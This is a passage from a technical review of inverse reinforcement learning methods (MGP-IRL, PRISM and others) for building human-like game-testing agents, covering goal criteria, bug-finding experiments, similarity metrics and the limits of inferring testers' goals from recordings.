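The objection is fair for subgoals that are single states, since a reward for one square doesn't carry over to another map. A person could look up what was on the square and rename the subgoal "key", but this doesn't always work, because the avatar may have stood next to both a key and a wall. The spatial model of Šošić and colleagues makes predictions for unvisited squares, but only on the same map.

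A single state also can't represent a goal such as checking half the walls, because many states satisfy it. On a level with 20 walls, there are 184,756 ways to choose ten of them.

Michini and How also define a feature subgoal, which avoids this objection. It includes all states with the same feature values. If the feature is the percentage of walls tested, one subgoal covers all 184,756 combinations and makes sense on any level with walls. A feature that shows whether the avatar has the key would also carry over to other levels.

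Their experiments didn't test this possibility. Their features were distances to fixed places on the grid, so the learned subgoals would have been just as useless on a new map. To adapt the method for testers, a researcher would have to choose features that describe contacts, as Ariyurek and colleagues did. Repetition limits and direction preferences would need extra features or a separate estimate.

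### Models that remember earlier steps

The temporal model assumes that people tend to keep a goal for a while, but it has no explanation for why they switch. Sheng and colleagues describe three other methods that model how goals change:

| Method | How goals change | Limitation, according to Sheng and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Dynamic IRL | The importance of each goal changes smoothly over time | Animals seem to switch abruptly, and the program has to recalculate values for every time step |
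| HIQL (Hierarchical Inverse Q-Learning) | The next goal depends only on the current one | It can't represent effects that build up, such as tiredness |
| SWIRL | The next goal also depends on the current state, and rewards can depend on recent states | The number of states grows rapidly with the length of the history |

A memoryless model such as HIQL gives a tester the same chance of giving up on walls after the first wall as after the twentieth, so it doesn't fit a tester who always checks five walls and then moves on. A model with a fixed window can include some history, but it must treat every sequence of recent states as a separate state. In a maze with 127 places, a window of two gives 127², or 16,129, states, and a window of five gives about 33 billion.

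Sheng and colleagues' method, PRISM (Probabilistic Recurrent Intention Switching Model), replaces both mechanisms with a recurrent neural network. The network processes a recording step by step, keeping a running summary of the steps so far, and outputs a probability for every intention at each step. Each intention has its own reward function and Boltzmann policy.

PRISM also uses expectation-maximisation, but it assigns intentions to actions instead of complete recordings. The probability of intention k at step i is

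P(k at step i) = fᵢₖ πₖ(sᵢ, aᵢ) / Σⱼ fᵢⱼ πⱼ(sᵢ, aᵢ)

where fᵢₖ is the network's output and πₖ(sᵢ, aᵢ) is the probability of the recorded action under intention k. For example, the network might give walls a probability of 0.6 and the door 0.4, because the tester has been checking walls. The tester then takes a step that has a probability of 0.1 under the walls intention and 0.5 under the door intention. The products are 0.06 and 0.20, so the probability of the door rises to 77%.

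In the maximisation step, the program trains the network to predict these probabilities and uses them to weight each action when estimating each intention's reward function. Sheng and colleagues proved that the program can do these two tasks separately without approximation. They calculate the rewards with inverse action-value iteration (IAVI), which finds a reward for every state and action by solving a set of equations. An optional penalty discourages the network from switching too often.

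### A frustrated agent, mice and robot arms

The first test of PRISM used a five-by-five grid with barriers and a simulated agent that could become frustrated. The agent headed for one corner, and a hidden counter rose by 1 whenever it met a barrier. The agent's chance of giving up and heading for the opposite corner was 15% times the counter, up to 90%. The counter returned to zero after a switch. The chance of switching therefore depended on the counter, which could not be determined from the agent's position and current goal.

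From 1,024 trajectories, PRISM learned to predict switches after repeated contact with barriers. It gave the highest probability to recordings that the researchers had held back from training. They also measured the error in the estimated values of the grid's states:

| Method | Error when heading for the goal | Error when giving up |
|---|---|---|
| PRISM | 2.40 | 5.60 |
| HIQL | 2.51 | 6.12 |
| IAVI with one reward function | 2.06 | 6.74 |

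A single reward function had lower error than PRISM when the agent was heading for the goal, although Sheng and colleagues write that PRISM had the lowest error for both intentions. PRISM did better on the rarer behaviour of giving up, but its error there was still more than twice its error for the goal.

Next, the researchers used 238 trajectories of 500 steps each, recorded from ten mice in a dark labyrinth with 127 places. The mice were short of water and could drink at one end point, but at most once every 90 seconds. With three intentions, PRISM found one reward function that led to the water, one that led back to the entrance and one for exploring. The periods it found also matched visits to the water and to the entrance.

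On held-out data, PRISM had a log-likelihood of −0.65 per step, compared with −0.73 for SWIRL, which means that PRISM gave a typical action a probability of 52% and SWIRL gave it 48%. With only one intention, the figure was 42%, so most of the improvement came from allowing several goals. Replacing the simple recurrent network with a transformer lowered the log-likelihood to −0.87, the same as with one intention.

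PRISM may have had an unfair advantage in these comparisons. The network's input at each step includes the action taken at that step. If the held-out score uses the network's output for the same step, that output is based partly on the action the model is supposed to predict. For example, if one intention favours left and another favours right, the network could select the intention that matches the action taken. The score would then overstate how well PRISM can predict what a mouse will do next.

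In the third test, people controlled a robot arm remotely while a camera recorded it. Sheng and colleagues sorted the camera images into 2,048 groups, which they used as states, and the arm's movements into 32 groups, which they used as actions. With four intentions and no labelled phases to learn from, PRISM separated approaching or leaving an object, grasping it, carrying it and making small adjustments.

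The log-likelihood kept rising as the researchers added intentions, from −1.81 with two to −0.82 with six. They chose four because with five or more, the segments became too short to interpret. Unlike Michini and How, they have to set the number of intentions themselves, and a higher log-likelihood doesn't show which number is right.

### What these methods would need from testers

None of these experiments involved game testing. The closest evidence from people comes from the highway driving, the remotely controlled robot arm, and work on students and patients. In *Offline Apprenticeship Learning for Human-Centric Environments*, Islam (2026) used an EM method to group students by the reward functions behind their study decisions. A second method, THEMES, also let the rewards change within a recording, and it did better than methods with fixed rewards on one student dataset and three hospital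 datasets. This supports the idea that people's goals change during a task, but students and doctors, unlike game testers, are not trying to break the system they use.

These methods would work on testers only if the same goals recurred often. The mice returned to the water repeatedly, so PRISM had many examples from which to learn one reward function. But a tester may check a fire only once, and if few others check it, a model with few intentions will probably merge that check with a more common goal. MGP-IRL can still keep the check as a separate goal, because it doesn't require a goal to appear in more than one segment.

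There would also have to be enough data. If the 427 recordings were spread evenly over the study's 12 levels, each level would have about 36. At 100 actions each, that is 3,600 actions per level, compared with 119,000 for the mice. PRISM's reward functions are tables for the states of one map, so it can't combine recordings from different levels, and the objection about places applies to it too.

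Contact features could solve this part of the problem. The maximisation step only needs an IRL method that can give some actions more weight than others, which MLIRL can do, so a researcher could replace IAVI with MLIRL and use contact features such as bumping into an untested wall. The network would need similar inputs, since it also learns from the states of a particular map. The work described here includes no results for this combination.

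The interaction state would still be necessary, because PRISM's network uses its memory only to choose an intention, and the rewards within that intention do not depend on what the tester has already checked. But PRISM's largest experiment had 2,048 states, far fewer than the interaction state would create.

Testers would also have to pursue their current goal fairly sensibly. Islam found that adding weaker demonstrations without ranking them by quality made the learned policy worse. In the tester study, some participants had much less experience than others, so a researcher might have to rank their recordings, perhaps by the number of bugs each tester found. That ranking could undervalue careful testers who checked parts of the game that had no bugs.

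Finally, an agent on a new level has to know when to move on to its next goal. PRISM labels each step only after the recording is complete. Sheng and colleagues tried a version that could follow goals as they change, but its reward functions were harder to interpret. With MGP-IRL, the agent can check the goal's criterion while it plays.

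## Running learned goals on new levels and counting the bugs found

MGP-IRL produces segments whose features have weights, repetition limits and direction preferences. These describe what the tester valued, but not how much checking they considered enough. A tester who bumps into nine walls and moves on has a different goal from one who bumps into all 27, even if each bump is worth the same to both.

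### Turning a segment into a test goal

Each feature's criterion supplies this amount as a percentage:

criterion = (contacts in the segment / objects of that kind on the board) × 100

A test goal is a list of features with their criteria. If the tester bumps into nine of the 27 walls on Ariyurek and colleagues' example level, the criterion for walls is 33%, so on a new level with 36 walls the agent should bump into 12 of them. If the tester also bumps into the door, the criterion for the door is 100%, and the agent should try the door on the new level too.

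A percentage scales with the size of the level, but it assumes that the tester was aiming for a share of the walls. Someone who stops after nine walls because nine seems like enough would also stop after nine on the larger level. Recordings from levels with different numbers of walls could show which rule a tester follows, but the program uses a percentage in every case.

The criterion also leaves out which walls the tester chose. Perhaps the tester picked the nine walls nearest the door because a gap there would let players skip the key, but the agent can meet its target with any 12 walls. If one of the 36 walls is faulty and the agent picks its 12 at random, it has a one in three chance of finding the fault.

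Some goals can't carry over to a new level because it lacks the object they involve. This happened on the last level of one of the study's games, and Ariyurek and colleagues mention it as a reason the agents resembled the testers less in that game.

### How an agent works through its goals

The feature weights reward single contacts. To make the agent finish a goal, the program adds a reward of 10ᶜ, where c is the goal's overall completion. It calculates c by multiplying together the completed fractions of each criterion, so c lies between 0 and 1.

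Ariyurek, Betin-Can and Surer (2020), in *Enhancing the Monte Carlo Tree Search Algorithm for Video Game Testing*, write out how their tree-search agent uses this. On top of the feature weights, each action earns the increase in the completion reward:

10^(c after the action) − 10^(c before the action)

If the goal is to bump into 12 walls, the agent earns 0.21 points for the first wall, 0.55 for the sixth and 1.75 for the twelfth, with 9 points for the whole goal. Each wall earns more than the one before, so the agent's incentive to finish grows as it progresses.

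Because the program multiplies the fractions, c stays at zero until the agent has made some progress on every feature. For example, if the goal is to bump into 12 walls and the door, an agent that bumps into all 12 walls first gets no completion reward until it bumps into the door, when it gets all 9 points.

Once a feature reaches its criterion, the program reduces the reward for further contacts of that type. An agent that has tested its 12 walls can still test a thirteenth, but it earns less reward for it.

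A recording usually produces several goals, and the agent pursues them in the same order as the tester. The program clears the interaction state between goals, so the agent may return to walls it has already tried when pursuing a later goal.

An agent may fail to complete a goal because the goal is impossible, such as hitting a door it can't reach, or because a bug blocks the way. The program can then stop or go on to the next goal. Ariyurek and colleagues chose to stop, which shows a developer where the problem occurred but means the agent never carries out the remaining checks. If the second of six goals is impossible on the new level, the agent never attempts the last four.

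### A completion threshold of 1%

A percentage that suits one level may be unrealistic on another, so the program has a criteria threshold, the overall completion at which it can accept a goal as met. The study set this threshold at 0.01, or 1%.

This appears to weaken the percentages considerably. If the goal is 12 walls, one wall gives 8.3% completion, well above the threshold. If the goal is to bump into 12 walls and hit 12 with the sword, one contact of each type gives 1/144, or 0.7%. A second bump raises this to 1.4%, so three contacts could be enough to pass the threshold for a goal that asks for 24.

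Arıyürek's thesis describes a less drastic rule. The agent moves on when it has fully completed the goal, or when it has run out of steps and completed a sufficient part of it. The 1% threshold would then matter only when the steps run out. The researchers tried limits from 50 to 300 steps and kept the one with the highest completion.

Under both rules, the rewards encourage agents to reach the 33% target but don't require it. The researchers don't report how much of each goal their agents completed, so an agent that passed a goal of 12 walls may have tested all 12 or only one.

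### The oracle

A finished run is just a list of actions, so to find bugs, the researchers replay the actions in the game while another program, the oracle, compares each step with the game's design.

The developer gives the oracle a scenario graph and a list of constraints. The scenario graph is a diagram of the stages of the game and the permitted moves between them. In the key-and-door game, the avatar starts without the key, then has the key, and then the door is gone. The constraints cover rules that don't involve a new stage, such as the rule that the avatar must never be on the same square as a wall. At each step, the oracle does the following:

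1. It checks the positions and contacts against the constraints.
2. It finds the stage in the graph that matches the board.
3. If the stage has changed, it checks that the graph permits the change.
4. It checks that the right contact caused the change.

For example, if the avatar dies, it must have touched a fire. If the game ends in a win while the door is still there and the avatar has no key, the oracle reports a bug.

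The oracle can miss a bug if the developer forgets a constraint. Ariyurek and colleagues knew what the oracle had to detect because they planted the bugs themselves, but a studio has to write its constraints without knowing what will go wrong.

The agent only has to trigger a bug, not recognise it. Human testers were probably scored the same way, since the researchers don't describe them reporting bugs.

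*Off-the-Shelf Autonomous Agents for Game Playtesting* (2026) describes a stricter test for agents based on language models. The agent must report each problem it observes, without access to the game's code. A second language model then compares the report with the code, a record of the run and a list of the planted bugs. It gives separate credit for real bugs that nobody planted and marks wrong reports as false positives. Ariyurek and colleagues count only planted bugs in their scores and don't report how often the oracle raised a false alarm.

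### Agents that need no recordings

Human-like agents depend on people having already tested the game. For comparison, Ariyurek and colleagues built synthetic agents, which get their goals from the scenario graph:

1. The program lists every path through the graph. The study's graphs have no loops, so the list is finite.
2. It turns each step of a path into a feature, such as picking up the key or opening the door.
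3. It lists other contacts that the game's objects make possible, such as hitting the key with the sword. These are the modifications.
4. It makes copies of each path and inserts one modification into each copy.
5. It turns each copy into a sequence of goals, with a criterion of 100% for the features from the original path.

Suppose the path has two features, picking up the key and opening the door, and there are five modifications. Each modification can go in two places, so the program produces up to 2 × 5 + 1 = 11 sequences, including the original. In one of them, the agent might have to pick up the key, hit a wall and then open the door.

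Each copy has only one modification because a bug can hide others. If hitting the key crashes the game, a run that starts by hitting the key never checks the walls.

The baseline agents, which follow only the designers' intended routes, use the original paths without modifications.

Both kinds of synthetic agent get goals made for the exact level they test, while human-like agents use goals from other levels. The synthetic agents therefore have better information about the level, but no information about how people test.

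### The experiment

Ariyurek and colleagues tested all these agents on three games with four levels each:

| Game | Board | What the player must do | Human recordings | Synthetic sequences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 6 × 7 | Take the key to the door | 118 | 28 |
| B | 8 × 9 | Push a water bucket into a fire, then take the key to the door | 173 | 234 |
| C | 10 × 11 | Push two halves of a key together, then take the key to the door | 136 | 88 |

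They planted 45 bugs by deleting rules, changing the order or names of the objects in a rule, and adding false rules. On one level of Game B, for example, the player can push the water bucket onto the key's square or into one particular wall. The player can also walk through a wall and win without the key.

The 15 participants first practised on levels without bugs. They could then test the levels in any order and as often as they liked.

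For each tester and each level, the researchers learned goals from that tester's recordings on the other three levels of the same game, then ran the agent on the level they had left out. That level had a new layout but shared most of its objects with the other three, so the experiment doesn't test whether goals carry over to a different game.

The researchers repeated the learning for all three merge thresholds. They ran Sarsa agents once and tree-search agents five times.

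The games are small, and the researchers deliberately left out enemies that move at random. With such enemies, an agent checking what happens when an enemy touches a particular object would have had to restart the game until the contact happened by chance.

Researchers know how many bugs they planted, which makes the score easy to calculate, but planted bugs may differ from the ones programmers make by accident. *Efficiently Finding Higher-Order Mutants* (2020) describes criticism of experiments that plant faults by changing one place in a program, since repairing a real fault often requires changes in several places. *Assessing Test Case Prioritization on Real Faults and Mutants* (2018) reports earlier research in which faults planted by hand made sets of tests seem less effective than they were, so planted faults don't necessarily make a method look good.

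Finding unknown bugs in a finished game would be stronger evidence. *AI for Games in the Foundation Model Era* (2026) mentions Wuji, a testing system that combines reinforcement learning with evolutionary search. Its evaluation included two commercial combat games and found three new bugs, which developers confirmed.

### Bugs found

The thesis gives these percentages for agents with a merge threshold of 0:

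| Tester | Game A | Game B | Game C |
|---|---|---|---|
| All humans combined | 90 | 100 | 90 |
| Average human | 42.7–56.0 | 29.5–46.3 | 26.7–43.7 |
| Human-like Sarsa agents combined | 100 | 90.5 | 70 |
| Synthetic Sarsa agents combined | 100 | 76.2 | 70 |
| Baseline Sarsa agents combined | 30 | 42.9 | 10 |

The ranges are 95% confidence intervals. A combined score counts a bug if anyone in the group found it.

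The human-like agents found far more bugs than the baseline agents in every game. Playing only as the designers intended misses most of these bugs. Goals learned on three levels can also help find bugs on a fourth.

The evidence that human recordings are better than synthetic goals is much weaker. The percentages fit totals of 10, 21 and 10 different bugs, which add up to 41 rather than 45, perhaps because the researchers counted repeated occurrences of the same bug as one. With these totals, the human-like agents found 36 bugs and the synthetic agents found 33. All three extra bugs were in Game B, and each result comes from a single Sarsa run, so the difference could be due to chance.

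The human-like agents were also at a disadvantage because they had no goals made for the level. They still matched the synthetic agents in games A and C without a scenario graph to guide them, which is a good result. But in this experiment the recordings added little for a studio that already has a scenario graph, and the oracle needs such a graph anyway.

Combined scores favour groups with more runs. Ariyurek and colleagues write that the synthetic agent beat most individual testers, but in Game B the synthetic agents had 234 sequences, while an average tester made about 12 recordings. The researchers acknowledge that the human-like agents ran more tests than the people they learned from. If every recording supplied goals for three other levels, 427 recordings would produce 1,281 runs.

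The researchers could have given every group the same number of actions and compared the bugs found, to check whether some groups tested better or just tested more. They report the average length of a run, but not how the number of bugs grew as they added runs.

Comparing individuals avoids part of this problem, though an agent may still have had more runs than its tester. In Game A, each human-like agent did at least as well as the individual humans. In Game B, the agents did better on average but couldn't match the best tester. In Game C, the human-like Sarsa agents beat the testers' individual scores, with one exception.

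An average tester found about a third of the bugs in games B and C, but the 15 testers together found nearly all of them. Ariyurek and colleagues conclude that finding testers who work differently is important. The human-like agents benefited from the same variety, because each had the goals of a different person.

The agents' weaker result in Game C has several possible causes. Players can push the two halves of the key together in many ways, and the researchers say their features couldn't capture the testers' different solutions. The agents also used only the direction preference All, which gave them no reason to try a wall from a second side.

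Human scores also depend heavily on the instructions. *Leveraging LLM Agents for Automated Video Game Testing* (2025) reports that human testers found about 18% of a set of planted bugs, while a language-model agent called TITAN found 82%. Those testers had five attempts and focused on finishing the task efficiently. Ariyurek and colleagues' testers had unlimited attempts and no directions on what to test, so neither human score is a general measure of how well people find bugs.

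### Adding randomness with tree search

Sarsa trains on a level until it has a policy for the whole run, which took between a few minutes and six hours, depending on the goals. Tree search needs no training and, at 300 milliseconds per move, can complete a 100-move run in 30 seconds.

Tree search also makes random choices, so runs can differ. Suppose an agent tests a random third of the walls in each run, and one wall is faulty. The agent has a 33% chance of finding the fault in one run, but an 87% chance of finding it at least once in five runs.

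In the original experiment, five tree-search runs with human-like goals together found 100% of the bugs in Game A, 90% in Game B and 90% in Game C. In Game C, the combined human score was also 90%, and Sarsa found 70%, but Sarsa had only one run.

For the 2020 follow-up, Ariyurek and colleagues compared five versions of tree search on the same games and recordings. With 300 milliseconds per move and human-like goals, they found the following percentages of bugs:

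| Version | What it does | Game A | Game B | Game C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | Scores positions by feature weights and goal completion | 100 | 75.6–84.0 | 68–90 |
| MixMax | Also gives some weight to a branch's best score, not just its average | 100 | 79.4–87.0 | 68–92 |
| Fast expansion | Reuses results from the previous move's search | 94–100 | 76.8–82.2 | 76–94 |
| Boltzmann rollout | Favours rewarding actions in its quick simulated play | 84–90 | 76.8–82.2 | 74–80 |
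| Single-player | Favours branches with very varied scores | 100 | 81.0–85.0 | 76–94 |

The ranges are 95% confidence intervals from five runs, so these scores are easier to compare with the single Sarsa run than the combined scores are. Every version's average was above Sarsa's 70% in Game C and below its 90.5% in Game B. The single-player version was the best overall for human-like goals, but its ranges overlap those of other versions.

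In Game B, three of the versions were about 7 to 11 points behind Sarsa at 300 milliseconds, measured from the middle of their ranges. The researchers write that these versions were only 3–5% behind, which is roughly true of the upper ends of the ranges. In Game C, some agents beat the combined human score of 90%, but also only at the upper ends of their ranges.

More search time generally helped. Raising the limit from 40 to 300 milliseconds increased the plain version's score in Game C from 60–68% to 68–90%. Fast expansion already scored 72–80% with the shorter limit because it didn't have to start each search from nothing.

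Tree search did less well with synthetic goals. At 300 milliseconds, the plain version found 61–71% of the bugs in Game B and 46–60% in Game C, compared with 76.2% and 70% for Sarsa. Ariyurek and colleagues think synthetic goals require the agent to look further ahead. The simulated play in the follow-up was only six moves long, so a reward on the other side of the board could easily be out of range.

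### Measuring how closely agents resemble testers

The cross-entropy score compares how often each type of contact occurs in the tester's run and in the agent's. Two contacts are of the same type if they share the two objects, the kind of action and the avatar's condition, whatever their position or direction. The formula is

H(p, q) = −Σ p(x) ln q(x)

Here p(x) is the share of the tester's contacts that are of type x, and q(x) is the agent's share. A lower score means a closer match. Suppose a tester bumps into six walls, hits three with the sword and bumps into the door once. Four agents with different runs would get these scores:

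| Agent's run | Wall bumps | Sword hits | Door bumps | Cross-entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same contacts in reverse order, on other walls | 6 | 3 | 1 | 0.90 |
| Ten times as many contacts | 60 | 30 | 10 | 0.90 |
| More sword hits than bumps | 3 | 6 | 1 | 1.11 |
| No contact with the door | 7 | 3 | 0 | Infinite |

The first agent gets the best possible score even though it starts where the tester finished and touches none of the same walls. The second gets the same score with a run ten times as long. In the last row, the agent never does something that the tester did once, which makes the score infinite. The researchers must have adjusted for this, but they don't explain how.

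The best possible score here is 0.90 because the tester made several types of contact. It would be zero for a tester who only bumped into walls. An agent can therefore get a higher score in a game with more types of contact even if it copies its testers equally well. Subtracting the best possible score would correct for this, giving the third agent 0.21 and a perfect match always zero.

Arıyürek's tables give these averages for human-like agents, with 300 milliseconds per move for tree search:

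| Agent | Game A | Game B | Game C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sarsa | 0.27–0.37 | 0.57–0.69 | 0.69–0.82 |
| Plain tree search | 0.65–0.75 | 1.00–1.07 | 1.05–1.12 |
| Fast expansion | 0.75–0.85 | 0.98–1.06 | 0.98–1.05 |
| Single-player tree search | 0.53–0.61 | 1.12–1.20 | 1.19–1.26 |

Within each game, Sarsa's contacts were the most similar to the testers'. This comparison is fair because all the agents learned from the same people. The increase from Game A to Game C is harder to interpret because the later games have more kinds of object, which allow more types of contact.

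The low scores in Game A also suggest that most contacts in each recording were of one type. If 90% of a tester's contacts are one type and 10% are another, the best possible score is 0.33 (using natural logarithms), which is in the middle of Sarsa's range. The dominant type may have been stepping onto floor squares, which the program also records as a contact. If so, an agent could score well mostly by walking around as much as the tester did.

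The researchers don't give scores for synthetic or baseline agents, or for one tester compared with another, so 0.3 could mean that an agent resembles its own tester or only that everyone who plays Game A makes similar contacts.

The text and tables also disagree in several places. The 2019 article and the thesis state that Sarsa's mean cross-entropy in Game C is below 0.5, but the table has 0.69–0.82. A few very high scores could explain the difference, because the text refers to a box plot, which normally marks the median rather than the mean. The text states that tree search has lower cross-entropy than Sarsa in all three games, while the tables show the opposite. The text's statement is probably a slip, because the sentence before it explains why tree search takes more actions, and the 2020 follow-up describes Sarsa's runs as more human-like.

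The follow-up also states that Sarsa's runs are shorter in every game, but in its table, human-like agents in Game C take 98–110 actions with Sarsa and 83–92 with single-player tree search at 300 milliseconds.

### What finer splitting changes

MGP-IRL split the recordings most at a merge threshold of 0 and left them mostly whole at 1.0. Ariyurek and colleagues found that average cross-entropy rose with the threshold, while the number of bugs found stayed the same or fell. The agents with a threshold of 0 were therefore the most human-like and found the most bugs, although the differences in cross-entropy were small in Game B.

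The researchers offer three explanations: simple goals are easier to complete than complex ones, separate goals prevent skipped checks, and separate goals preserve the tester's order.

The results fit these explanations but don't show which one is right. The cross-entropy measure doesn't account for order, so a better score can't show that the agents preserved it. Splitting also makes more rewards available, because the program clears the interaction state after each goal. An agent with ten goals can earn rewards for the same wall ten times, while an agent with one goal soon runs out of rewards. The agent with ten goals may find more bugs just because it makes more contacts.

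The study doesn't include three controls that would help explain its results. The first is an agent given the same goals in random order and the same number of steps. If it found as many bugs, the tester's order wouldn't matter for these games. The other two are an agent given another tester's goals and an agent given goals with the same features but random weights. If those agents did equally well, the benefit would come from having many small goals that involve contacts, and the IRL step would add little.

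### Finding more bugs while resembling testers less

*Automated Video Game Testing Using Synthetic and Humanlike Agents* (Ariyurek, Betin-Can and Sürer, 2021), the journal version of the study, states that MGP-IRL makes agents more human-like and better at finding bugs. Both improved when the researchers lowered the merge threshold.

The more human-like search method didn't always find more bugs. In Game C, Sarsa was much closer to the testers than single-player tree search was, with a cross-entropy of 0.69–0.82 compared with 1.19–1.26, but it found only 70% of the bugs, compared with 76–94%. In Game B, the more human-like method found more bugs.

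In the follow-up, Ariyurek and colleagues caution that an agent that behaves more like its tester won't necessarily find more bugs. The agent uses the tester's goals to choose what kinds of contact to try. Random moves make its run less like the tester's, but they also vary from run to run, so repeated runs can find different bugs. A studio that wants to find as many bugs as possible could therefore keep the learned goals but let its agents pursue them differently from the tester.

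## Why a trajectory does not settle what the tester wanted

A human-like agent can pursue a tester's goals only if a program has worked them out correctly. Getting from a recording to a reward function that works on a new level takes four premises:

1. The features cover what the tester cares about.
2. The tester knows how the game works and makes only small, random errors.
3. Only one reward function fits the recording.
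4. That reward function means the same thing on another level.

All four can fail in game testing, often without leaving any sign in the recording.

### Goals that contact counts can't describe

As Ariyurek and colleagues acknowledge, linear features couldn't capture the testers' different ways of joining the two halves of the key in Game C.

Suppose a block of walls stands between the two halves. One tester pushes the left half around the top of the block, another pushes it around the bottom, and both need six pushes. Each recording contains six contacts between the avatar and the left half, and one contact between the two halves. The features contain no positions, and in Game C they also ignore direction, so the two recordings have the same features. An agent rewarded for each push can also earn that reward by pushing the half into a corner, where the avatar can't get behind it to push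 it out.

A designer could add a feature that rewards bringing the halves closer together. The reward would still be a weighted sum, so the choice of features matters as much as the summing. But the designer would have to know beforehand that distance matters, and the halves may first have to move apart to get around the block.

An agent may not need the tester's solution, though. If joining the halves earns a large enough reward, the agent can look for its own way to join them, which is enough to check that the puzzle can be solved. But it may miss a bug that appears on only one route, such as a faulty wall below the block.

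A recording can also lack something the tester saw. *Quantifying Potential Observation Missingness in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Benac, Hüyük and colleagues, 2026) discusses this problem in healthcare, where a good decision can look poor because the data omit information the decision-maker had. IRL may then learn a misleading reward. In a game, a tester might walk up to a wall because its texture flickers, while the recorded state shows an ordinary wall. Benac and colleagues look for the smallest changes to the recorded observations that would make the person's actions look optimal. A studio could use these changes to decide which moments to ask a tester about.

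### Testers who are still finding out how the game works

IRL methods usually assume that the person in the recording knows what each action will do. A tester often acts to find that out.

Suppose a tester thinks there is a 5% chance that a certain wall lets the avatar through. If finding this bug is worth 10 points to the tester, pushing the wall is worth 0.5 points. The tester pushes it and finds that it is solid, so pushing it again is worth nothing. The tester pushed the wall only to learn whether it was solid. But a reward-learning program whose data already lists the wall as solid can explain the push only as a mistake or as a wish to touch walls.

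In simple cases this makes no difference to the agent. A feature that pays 0.5 points for the first contact with each wall, and nothing for later ones, produces the same behaviour as curiosity about each wall. The difference appears when one wall tells the tester something about the others. Here are two testers who both want to find false walls on a level with 27 of them:

| What the tester believes | Walls tested | Criterion the program learns |
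|---|---|---|
| One rule covers all walls, so they all work or all fail | 1 | 4% |
| Each wall could have its own fault | 27 | 100% |

Either belief is reasonable in the study's games. Deleting a rule can make every wall faulty, but on one level of Game B only one wall lets the water bucket in. On a new level with 36 walls, an agent with the 4% criterion would aim to check only one or two, even if the tester would have checked them all once told that a single wall could be faulty.

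The inferred reward can also be wrong if the program uses information the tester didn't have. MGP-IRL replays each recording in the game the tester played, including its bugs. If it also plans with that game's rules, the inference rests on the assumption that the tester knew about every false wall from the start.

Suppose the avatar is next to a false wall, and the door is three actions away through the wall but nine actions away by the normal route. With a weight of 10 for the door and a discount of 0.95, going through the wall is worth 9.0 and taking the normal route is worth 6.6. Ariyurek and colleagues set β, which controls how closely choices follow the Q-values, to 5. If these are the only two options, the model gives the normal route a probability of about 1 in 155,000.

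A tester who doesn't know about the false wall will take the normal route without hesitation. The program can make that choice more probable by lowering the door's weight or giving wall contact a negative weight. MGP-IRL excludes features with negative weights from its goals, so the agent might never get an instruction to check walls.

One remedy would be to model the tester as planning with the designed rules until they meet the bug, and with the actual rules afterwards. That would explain the long walk to the door, but not why a tester pushes a wall that should be solid. To explain the push, the model also has to include the tester's suspicion that the wall may be faulty. *Supervised Reward Inference* (2025) mentions existing methods that allow for false beliefs and short-sighted planning. To use one on testers, a researcher would still have to decide which faults a tester might suspect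 and how the result of one check changes what the tester expects from the next.

### Goals and mistakes can explain the same play

Even a perfect record of what someone does doesn't show how much of it they intended. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) divides the explanation of behaviour into a reward function and a planner, which turns rewards into a policy and so contains all of a person's reasoning, good and bad. IRL has to infer both from the policy alone.

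Suppose a tester bumps into nine walls and then opens the door. At least four explanations fit:

| What the tester wants | How the tester plans |
|---|---|
| To test walls and then the door | Sensibly |
| To avoid walls and the door | By reversing every preference |
| Nothing | By following a fixed habit |
| To make exactly these moves | By taking the move with the highest immediate reward |

Armstrong and Mindermann prove that any reward function can explain any policy if the planner is free to vary, since a planner can ignore the reward and always produce the same policy. They also apply an earlier theorem about agents that don't know the true reward. Whatever such an agent does, its loss under some possible reward function is at least half the largest loss any agent could suffer.

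Preferring the simplest explanation does not rule out the fixed habit. Armstrong and Mindermann measure an explanation's simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that outputs it. A short extra step turns any planner-reward pair into the policy it produces, so no pair can be much simpler than the policy. The fixed-habit explanation is the policy plus a few lines, so it is one of the simplest. This is true even if the tester's moves follow from a goal, because the program for the habit can calculate the moves from that goal and then discard the goal.

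Preferring simpler explanations doesn't rule out the reversed explanation either, because the reversed explanation only adds a minus sign to the reward and another to the planner in the sensible one.

The claim that the correct explanation is more complicated than the habit rests on an argument, not a proof. A correct account would have to describe a person's biases precisely. In one experiment, for example, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and Armstrong and Mindermann ask why the effect seems stronger for chocolate than for wine. People also disagree about what is rational, and the same person may change their mind. The results also depend on using a programming language in which basic steps, such as reversing a sign, take little code.

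More recordings won't necessarily show what the tester wanted, because the same kinds of explanation will fit them too. But Armstrong and Mindermann don't consider the problem hopeless. People constantly judge what others want and where they go wrong, and people often agree in these judgments. They must therefore share some assumptions that don't come from observation alone, which Armstrong and Mindermann call normative assumptions.

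Studios can defend several such assumptions. They asked testers to look for bugs, so they can dismiss the idea that a tester was trying to avoid bugs. They can also ask a tester about a puzzling move. The argument is therefore a smaller problem for game testing than for attempts to infer everything a person values. Still, a good fit to the recordings doesn't confirm the assumed planner, because a different planner with different goals could fit just as well.

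### When the model of the tester is wrong

Ariyurek and colleagues chose MLIRL partly because it copes with slight mistakes and noise. It assumes that errors are random and become rarer the more reward they lose. But a tester who forgets that the avatar has a sword never hits a wall with it, however useful that would be. MLIRL then infers that the tester doesn't value hitting walls, and ten more recordings of the same kind make that inference look stronger.

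*Supervised Reward Inference* summarises two discouraging results about such errors. Skalse and Abate showed in 2022 that a wrong model of behaviour almost always leads to an incorrect reward function. The second result, from 2023, is that in games with continuous actions, such as steering by any angle, even a tiny error in the model can cause an almost unlimited error in the estimated reward parameters. The study's grid games have only six actions, so the second result doesn't apply to them directly.

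An incorrect reward function can still produce good behaviour. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Villin, Freihaut and colleagues, 2026) measures how much an agent loses under the expert's true reward when it uses the learned one. The paper reports that its guarantees still hold if the model of the expert is wrong, for example because β is incorrect, but with an additional error proportional to how far the expert is from optimal. The guarantees are therefore much more useful for a tester who makes occasional mistakes than for one who spends half the run learning how the game works.

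The discount is another assumption about the tester. Suppose a tester has time either to bump into a wall one action away or to open a door six actions away, and chooses the wall. With a discount of 0.95, the wall's weight must be at least 77% of the door's. With a discount of 0.5, which describes a more impatient tester, it only has to be at least 3%, so we can infer almost nothing from the choice about which the tester prefers.

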